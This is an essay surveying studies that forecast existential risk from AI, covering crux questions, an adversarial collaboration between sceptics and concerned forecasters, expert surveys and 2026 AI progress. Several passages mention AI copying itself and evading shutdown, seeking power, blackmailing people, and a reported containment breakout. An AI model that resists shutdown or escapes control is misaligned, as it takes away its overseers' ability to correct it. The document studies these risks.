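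Most of the ideas were too vague to forecast, so the researchers rewrote them as 75 questions with detailed criteria. One interviewee had imagined AI depriving many people of control over their own lives. The finished question lists several events, any of which would count, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters rated the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each, and then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, such as whether a computer would pass a particular version of the Turing test by 2030. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times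 as informative, but that result could more easily have been due to chance.

These three questions were among the most informative for the superforecasters:

| Event | Average chance of a yes | Average change in estimate after a yes | Average share of the oracle's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the world's response hasn't reduced the risk | 6% | × 23 | 6.3% |
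| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of voting, their bank accounts, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | × 13 | 3.6% |
| By 2050, developers have to disable an expensive AI system that has sought power | 38% | × 2.4 | 1.6% |

The second row seems to break the rule that an estimate can't rise above p/q, because a 16% chance of a yes allows at most about a sixfold rise. The averages are inconsistent because they combine people with very different forecasts. One superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so for that person the question had 25% of the oracle's value. The others thought the event much more likely, but on average their estimates would have barely changed. Without that one superforecaster, the question's average value falls from 3.6% of the oracle's to about 0.5%.

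McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer because an unusual opinion in a group of eight might represent a real faction among forecasters. Keeping it is reasonable but makes the ranking fragile. Based on their published averages, removing that one answer would cut the advantage of the interview questions from nine times to roughly six. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

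The comparison also somewhat favored the interview questions, because the same eight superforecasters had helped choose which of them reached the final round, while the researchers picked the platform questions for their popularity. People who write questions for forecasting sites usually aren't trying to predict extinction. The interview questions were nine times as informative, but the average one for 2030 still provided only about 1.2% as much information as the oracle.

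Eleven experts, who put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, also rated some of the questions. The most informative one for them, with nearly 15% of the oracle's value, was whether there would still be no AGI that had passed alignment tests by 2070. A yes would raise the experts' estimates by about half on average but lower the superforecasters' by about a fifth. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of aligned AGI as a sign that there might be no AGI at all. Two people can therefore agree that something has happened and still disagree about whether its Bayes factor is above or below one.

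Seven of the superforecasters also considered four events together: the three in the table and a fourth, in which experts conclude that pathogens capable of causing extinction will be feasible and cheap to make. If all four happened, their average estimate would rise about elevenfold, from 0.94% to 10%. If none did, it would fall by about 70%. This average also depends heavily on one person, whose own estimate was 4.2%.

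Nobody knows whether people can make accurate forecasts of this kind. The participants' first answers were often inconsistent, making "the crux happens and AI causes extinction" more likely than extinction alone. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again after the first questions resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their minds by as much as they predicted. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened ten questions from the study to the public, which could provide a larger sample.

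The interviews took a lot of work, and AI might eventually do some of it. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to propose cruxes for 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket, then measured how far the market price moved when each crux was resolved. The best models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments. More capable models did better, so newer ones may have improved on this. But the test depends on prices that move within days of an answer, and no market offers a comparable measure for human extinction by 2100.

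## Why do forecasters who hear each other's arguments stay far apart?

The organisers of the 2022 tournament wanted its 169 forecasters to persuade each other as well as to predict. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion over four months, with incentives to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Even so, the experts and superforecasters ended about as far apart on AI as they began.

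Forecasters who stay far apart after hearing each other's arguments must have started from different probabilities, doubt each other's reasoning, or not really know what the others think. A theorem by Robert Aumann helps narrow the explanations to these three. He proved that two perfectly rational people must have equal estimates if they start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the theorem may not apply to real disputes, mainly because people rarely start from the same probabilities.

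Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. However, an unbiased forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability would make the same forecasts.

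Critics of the tournament thought the participants stayed far apart because they hadn't argued enough. One participant wrote that team discussion had dwindled. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many forecasters had never properly encountered the case for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2023 study of the concerned and the sceptics partly to find out whether the critics were right.

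### Eight weeks of argument

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The paper appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*, following a longer report the year before.

The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from tournament participants who had given good reasons for putting the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other people in the effective altruism movement referred the 11 concerned participants. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each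 participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's position.

The event they forecast was narrower than most definitions of existential catastrophe. It required either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not have counted.

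| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it's unclear whether they became more worried as a group. The concerned group became less worried, with six members lowering their estimates and none raising them, but much of this change may have come from the news rather than the debate. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six said they were encouraged by how seriously governments and the public were taking AI risk. One of the other three had learned more about how often animals died out after humans arrived, possibly from the debate.

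Some members of the two groups were closer than the medians suggest. The most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%, so their forecasts were closer to each other than to the typical forecast in their own groups.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median estimate was 1%, about ten times their median for an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's median rose only to 32%. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore explains part of the sceptics' low estimates, but the two medians still differed by a factor of 32 for a disaster that would leave up to three billion people alive.

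### Whether they understood each other

The researchers tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first, suggested by critics, was that the two groups had not engaged with each other or did not understand each other's arguments.

At the end, participants gave the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group accurately reported that the sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps, that killing everyone would be hard and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics reported that the concerned group thought alignment was difficult, progress was fast and companies had incentives to be careless. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

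The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left out an important one, that survival requires many things to go right. It was the first argument on the concerned group's own list, and a reader pointed out the omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study. The argument reverses the sceptics' main one. Someone who misses it may be able to list the reasons for worry without understanding why the concerned group expects disaster by default.

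Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this first explanation "moderate" in one part of the report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right because, as they acknowledge, summarising an argument is a fairly low standard of understanding. The sceptics also received extra reading and three question sessions with AI risk specialists, so the study was a better test of whether sceptics would respond to the case for concern than of whether concerned forecasters would respond to the sceptics' case.

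### What each group was waiting to see

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree much more once they know what happened. The researchers and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of the best 33, and about an hour on each of four questions.

The table shows the most informative questions due by 2030. "After a yes" is the median estimated probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens. The starting medians were 25% for the concerned and 0.1% for the sceptics.

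| Event by 2030 | Mattered most to | Concerned: chance | Concerned: after a yes | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
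| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Both | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | Sceptics | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |
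| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system that has sought power | Sceptics | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| The US and China join a well-funded international AI safety body | Sceptics | 25% | 17% | 15% | 0.1% |

The concerned forecasters mostly wanted to know whether alignment was becoming easier, while the sceptics were more interested in whether anything could kill everyone and whether AI would start behaving as the theory predicts. An agreed solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2% but leave the sceptics' median unchanged, because many sceptics already doubted that AI would want to harm people.

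The best question for narrowing the gap was about AI copying itself and evading shutdown. METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would have to answer it. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, and this question, counting both its quick and longer versions, was the best available for 49 of the 121 pairs.

Learning the answer would still narrow the gap only slightly. In the median pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake gave an estimate of 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael gave 22.9%. A yes would raise Yael's estimate to 30.5% and barely change Blake's, widening their gap. A no, which both thought more likely, would lower Yael's to 19.4%. On average, the gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

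People can disagree even about what this question means and what a yes would imply. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong asked whether evading shutdown meant restarting copies on other machines or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which would be much harder. Some concerned participants said a yes would make them worry less, because it would mean testers were catching dangerous abilities in time.

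Six questions were worth nothing to the median member of either group:

- whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030
- whether AI alone would write five review articles in good journals and five top-ten apps
- whether concern about AI would split along US party lines
- whether the US government would require tests before companies deploy AI systems
- whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of AI adopting goals such as gaining resources because they help with other goals
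- whether 40% of a panel of biologists and other scientists would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals

Participants gave various reasons for ignoring these topics, which people often discuss as though they would settle the argument. Many considered 4% growth unremarkable, and some thought that demonstrations of AI adopting such goals would be too easy to produce. The sceptics' low estimates didn't depend on AI being bad at intellectual work. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, and the median sceptic would not have changed their estimate of the risk if AI succeeded.

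Participants disagreed about what faster economic growth would mean for the risk. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their estimates of catastrophe, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Even the concerned participants split five to six on the direction of the change.

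The results count against the second explanation, but 5% isn't necessarily a limit, because nobody forecast what would happen if several of these events occurred together. People may also have imagined different events for the same question. If the question was about an AI that resists being switched off, a worried person might picture one defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless program that technically meets the criteria.

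The conditional forecasts were also unstable. The concerned group was asked how likely catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents. Their median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. After about an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The group also predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three members lowered theirs within weeks because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

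### The next thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups expect different things in the long term. They agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned at 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

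The sceptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought that some important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The concerned group replied that AI could speed up its own development, and that it wouldn't need robots if it could persuade, bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

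Participants also forecast a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, covering extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. These are the medians for when at least one would happen:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within the 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

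The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Ezra Karger used the total chances in the last row, 40% and 30%, to argue that much of the disagreement is about timing.

In the table, the concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 is more than 150 times the sceptics'. Also counting milder disasters, with the same deadline, reduces the ratio to 4.6, and extending the deadline to 3023 reduces it to 1.3. Most of the convergence in the ratio therefore comes from the broader outcomes. In percentage points, however, the broader outcomes widen the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period narrows it to 10. Karger's interpretation fits the change in percentage points better than the change in the ratio.

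The two groups' forecasts for the milder disasters were sometimes very close. The sceptics put the chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100 at 4%, compared with the concerned group's 2%. They disagreed most about the chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, which the concerned group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%.

### Long arguments and precedents

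The fourth explanation was that the groups think differently about the world in general, including AI. Besides their different reference classes, Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the concerned gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments could predict much. According to Karger, as summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), sceptics also generally see the world as more resilient, and the groups disagree about people's ability to coordinate and regulate AI.

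Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary, so each could ask the other for proof. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species which had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would soon die out, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

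A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement offered a less psychological explanation for why the concerned group favours long arguments. Its members predict a break with precedent, so they have to explain what will be different this time, which takes several steps. If this is right, they might not favour long arguments on other subjects.

Another reader agreed that this was probably the explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned forecasters' case. In this reader's view, long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and nobody deserves credit for defending the harder position. The reader added that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough.

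The first part of that reply is convincing, because needing a long argument doesn't make a conclusion more reliable. The second part is weaker, because the superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that stayed open for months rather than decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall. The sceptics' arguments failed to move the concerned too, so the same reasoning would count against those arguments, though less heavily.

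It's also hard to say how long the argument for concern is. One concerned participant summarised it in a sentence, saying that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. The sceptics' appeal to precedent looks shorter partly because they leave one step unstated, that AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that matter.

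### Peers, temperament and motives

Rosenberg and colleagues found that, of the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. Learning whether the alignment researchers had halved their estimates was worth 2.4% as much to the median concerned participant as an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen, and nothing to the median sceptic. The superforecasters' future opinions were worth 1.15% of the oracle to the sceptics and 0.43% to the concerned.

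This could be conformity, but the researchers think participants more likely treated their peers' opinions as evidence. If people whose judgement I trust changed their minds, I would assume they had learned something important. This is reasonable, but it means opinions can't spread without trust, and eight weeks of debate didn't create much trust between the groups. One sceptic said of the alignment researchers that "they seem to think very differently to me".

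Agreement within a group is also weaker evidence than it looks, because eleven people who have read the same essays and discussed them with the same friends don't provide eleven independent opinions. This is a particular worry for the concerned group because of how the researchers recruited its members, although nine of the sceptics also belonged to one community, the superforecasters.

There is little evidence on whether personality helps explain the disagreement. The sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, so Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that they may be more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned might be more open to new experiences. But the researchers had picked the sceptics from people who took part in a long tournament and wrote good explanations, which would favour conscientious people whatever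 they thought about AI. As far as the report describes, nobody in the study took a personality test, and neither trait would show whose estimate was better.

Motives may also explain the gap. The reader who criticised long arguments thought the concerned had more at stake, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster could raise their estimate from 0.1% to 2% without losing much. That is a fair reason for the concerned to check their reasoning carefully. But superforecasters may have motives of their own, such as pride in not being carried away by dramatic stories, and it's easy to invent a motive for anyone.

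Scientists in other fields who work with their opponents don't always change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part in these collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of those scientists had new experimental results to discuss, while the AI forecasters had only each other's arguments and the news, so the forecasters' small changes are less surprising.

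### A talk at Harvard

Arguments may have more effect on people who haven't heard them before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the pessimistic reviewer of Carlsmith's report, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

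About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket. This overstates the change, because 54 people chose the same bracket both times. Of the rest, 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

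| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject.) The newcomers hadn't started out noticeably less worried than everyone else, so they weren't simply catching up. This fits the idea that people respond to an argument the first time they hear it and have little reason to respond again. If so, the forecasters in 2023 may have kept their estimates because they had already accounted for most of what they heard. The apparent fall among experts comes from only two people, so it can't support any conclusion.

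The survey can't show that the arguments themselves changed anyone's mind. It had no control group, such as an audience that heard a talk arguing the risk was low, and one of its two authors was the speaker. People who have just listened to a warning may also feel they ought to sound worried, especially newcomers with no settled view. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both this pressure and the fact that people who choose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* aren't typical of the public. Nobody surveyed the audience again to see whether the change lasted.

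The change in the Harvard audience's mean, if treated as one person's update, corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1.3. The sceptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.12% corresponds to a factor of 1.2, and the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% to a factor of 1.3 in the other direction. A sceptic at 0.12% would need about twenty more updates the size of the Harvard audience's to reach 20%, each based on a new, independent reason.

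## How much do faster AI progress and society's response change the estimate?

Forecasters in the 2023 study changed their estimates only slightly in response to arguments, but by 2030 everyone will be able to see how far AI has progressed. In the ninth wave of its LEAP surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe if progress up to 2030 was slow, and if it was rapid. The table gives their median answers, along with their median estimates when no rate of progress was specified.

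| Chance of a global catastrophe from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for AI in 2030, and even the slow one involves substantial progress. In that scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do about half the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs. In the rapid scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds and workers. It compresses years of research into months or days and writes prize-winning novels,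 and robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world. All three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

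They also disagreed about how much AI would be involved in other catastrophes. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Combined with the table, these shares imply a risk of roughly 5% from all other causes in both scenarios. So the typical expert doesn't seem to expect rapid AI progress to make wars or pandemics much less dangerous, though figures calculated from medians are approximate.

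Someone with the median views who became certain of rapid progress would double their estimate for 2100, from 5% to 10%. That change is small compared with the gap in the 2023 study, where the concerned group's estimate was more than 150 times the sceptics'. Forecasters seem to disagree more about what powerful AI would do than about how soon it will arrive. Karger and colleagues found something similar in experts' forecasts of US economic growth around 2050. Whether AI progress was rapid accounted for only about 5% of the variation, and the rest was uncertainty and disagreement about what would happen at a given level of progress.

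### How likely the experts think rapid progress is

The table also gives a rough idea of how likely the experts think rapid progress is. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, and w were the chance of rapid progress, then

overall risk = w × (risk if rapid) + (1 − w) × (risk if slow)

For 2030, w would be (0.3 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or about 24%. The same calculation gives 25% for 2050 and 38% for 2100. The three values should be equal, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 regardless of the deadline for the catastrophe.

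One reason for the mismatch is that the formula applies to one person's probabilities and not to a group's medians. Three imaginary forecasters show the problem:

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Ben | 1% | 5% | 30% | 2.2% |
| Chloe | 8% | 30% | 50% | 19% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 30% | 2.8% |

Each forecaster's estimates are consistent with one another. But calculating the chance of rapid progress from the three median risks alone gives 10%, while the median forecaster's estimate is 30%.

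The calculation also leaves out the moderate scenario, which the experts consider the most likely. In February 2026, according to Karger and colleagues, LEAP's median expert put the probability of slow progress at about 24%, moderate progress at 50% and rapid progress at 20%. Scaled to add up to 100%, these probabilities imply, under the same formula, that the risk in a moderate world is about 0.1% by 2030, 1.3% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. Each figure falls between those for the slow and rapid scenarios, so the experts' answers are reasonably consistent.

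### Votes reported as probabilities

The chance of rapid progress is harder to pin down than these figures suggest, because of the error in LEAP's first report, which presented predicted vote shares as probabilities. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is AI progress to be rapid?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice in 2030?
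- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked the third question, but the report's main text described the answers as responses to the first, and a footnote described the second.

The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The share this forecaster should expect is

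0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The experts' average answer was 23%. Under the same assumptions about the panel, a forecaster who gave that answer would think rapid progress only about 4% likely. Some respondents probably answered a different question, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

Ezra Karger defended asking about the panel because researchers can score a prediction about a vote, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress has been. He also said the report's main findings didn't depend on this question. titotal accepted both points but wanted the survey to also ask what people themselves believed. Karger and colleagues later asked forecasters for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. Those answers are at least probabilities, but they still depend on what forecasters think of the panel's judgement.

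Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also raised an objection that the new wording doesn't address. Bouchard thought the "slow" scenario was already very ambitious and put the chance of AI reaching it by 2030 well below 0.1%. Panellists have to choose the closest of the three scenarios, so "slow" would also cover a world in which AI had hardly improved since 2025. The risk in that world could be lower than the table's top row suggests.

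The same rule may inflate the figure for rapid progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the panel does agree by then, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it does so by 2039, or about 20% overall. But the median expert also gave 20% to the rapid scenario, which is set nine years earlier and requires excellent robots too. Perhaps many experts expect a world that is closer to "rapid" than to "moderate" but falls well short of the full description.

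### How fast AI moved in 2026

AI's progress in 2026 gives some reason to raise the estimate, whatever the right starting figure. METR measures progress by the "time horizon" of AI systems. A system with a one-hour horizon at 80% reliability has an 80% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person an hour. When the eighth wave of the LEAP survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

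The pace has also increased. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's update at the start of the year, the time horizon used to double about every seven months but has recently doubled about every three and a half months. However, the measure is nearing its upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are also tidier than most real work and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

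A more dramatic sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist released the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

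There are several reasons not to treat this as a sevenfold acceleration in AI as a whole:

- The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the benefit of the delayed research all at once. If so, the rate should fall again.
- Loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out.
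- Two broader indices of AI capability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they make use of longer outputs.

The evidence for an earlier acceleration is broader. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

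LEAP's panel raised its forecast of AI's importance only slightly between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Both times, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. These answers are only indirect evidence of whether participants' timelines shortened, because the question was about AI's impact rather than when it would arrive.

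The panel gave its second set of answers before OpenAI published the loss data and before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous open questions in mathematics. In 2025, the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.

Suppose a reader accepts the panel's figures and thinks the events of 2026 were three times as likely in a world heading for rapid progress as in either of the other two scenarios. The chance of rapid progress would rise from 21% to about 45%, but the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would rise only from 5% to about 6.5%. Even if the events were ten times as likely, the chance of a catastrophe would rise only to about 8%. For a larger change, the reader would also have to revise the forecasts of catastrophe within each scenario, perhaps because the speed of progress had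 made them doubt their assumptions about what powerful AI would do.

### Would slowing AI down reduce the risk?

The forecast risk by 2100 is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, but this doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. A conditional forecast gives the risk in worlds where progress happens to be slow, and those worlds may also be safer for other reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute comes close to treating the difference as causal when it writes that "moving from the slow world to the rapid world" implies a fivefold increase in risk.

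*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the problem with an election. Voters may choose the opposition because the economy is already doing badly, and it may stay bad afterward. A forecaster who expects this should say that a bad economy is more likely if the opposition wins, even if its victory does no harm.

An arms race could have the same effect in AI. Suppose there is an even chance that the US and China end up in one. Progress is rapid in 80% of worlds with a race and 20% of worlds without one. The race makes both countries careless, so the risk of catastrophe is 10% with a race and 1% without, and the speed of progress makes no difference at all. A well-informed forecaster would still give a much higher risk if progress is rapid:

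Risk if rapid: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

Risk if slow: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

In this example, a law that slowed AI down without ending the race would not save any lives. The real gap is probably at least partly causal, because the panel's main explanation is that faster progress would give people less time to adapt. We can't tell from the forecasts how large the causal part is.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking forecasters to estimate the risk if progress is slow but the race continues. Alexander notes that covering ten such factors would take 2¹⁰ combinations, far too many for human forecasters but possibly manageable for AI ones. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. They can't rerun the real world this way, so forecasts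 about AI will be much harder to check.

Even if the gap were purely causal, it wouldn't settle whether to slow AI down, because rapid progress could also save lives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The extra four percentage points of catastrophic risk by 2050 amount to at least 32 million expected deaths. At 1.15 million fewer disease deaths a year, rapid progress would take about 28 years to save that many people. This comparison leaves out AI's other benefits and the effects of a catastrophe on survivors and later generations.

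### Warnings and restrictions

The forecasts also depend on how society responds, and many people expect a frightening accident to prompt that response. LEAP's experts gave the "AI harm event" a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and they think that if it happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. Smaller incidents could also serve as warnings. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

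Governments may act before anything worse happens. The median expert and the median superforecaster surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Respondents who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model showed that AI was already dangerous enough for governments to restrict it. Those who expected a late one thought such voluntary restraint would make government action seem unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

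On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a yes because Anthropic had already released the models, but it is still some evidence that governments are willing to step in.

Companies have begun to discuss limits as well. Pachocki proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but listed weaknesses in using loss to set limits. So far these are only proposals, and they are better evidence of what companies consider reasonable than of what they would do under pressure.

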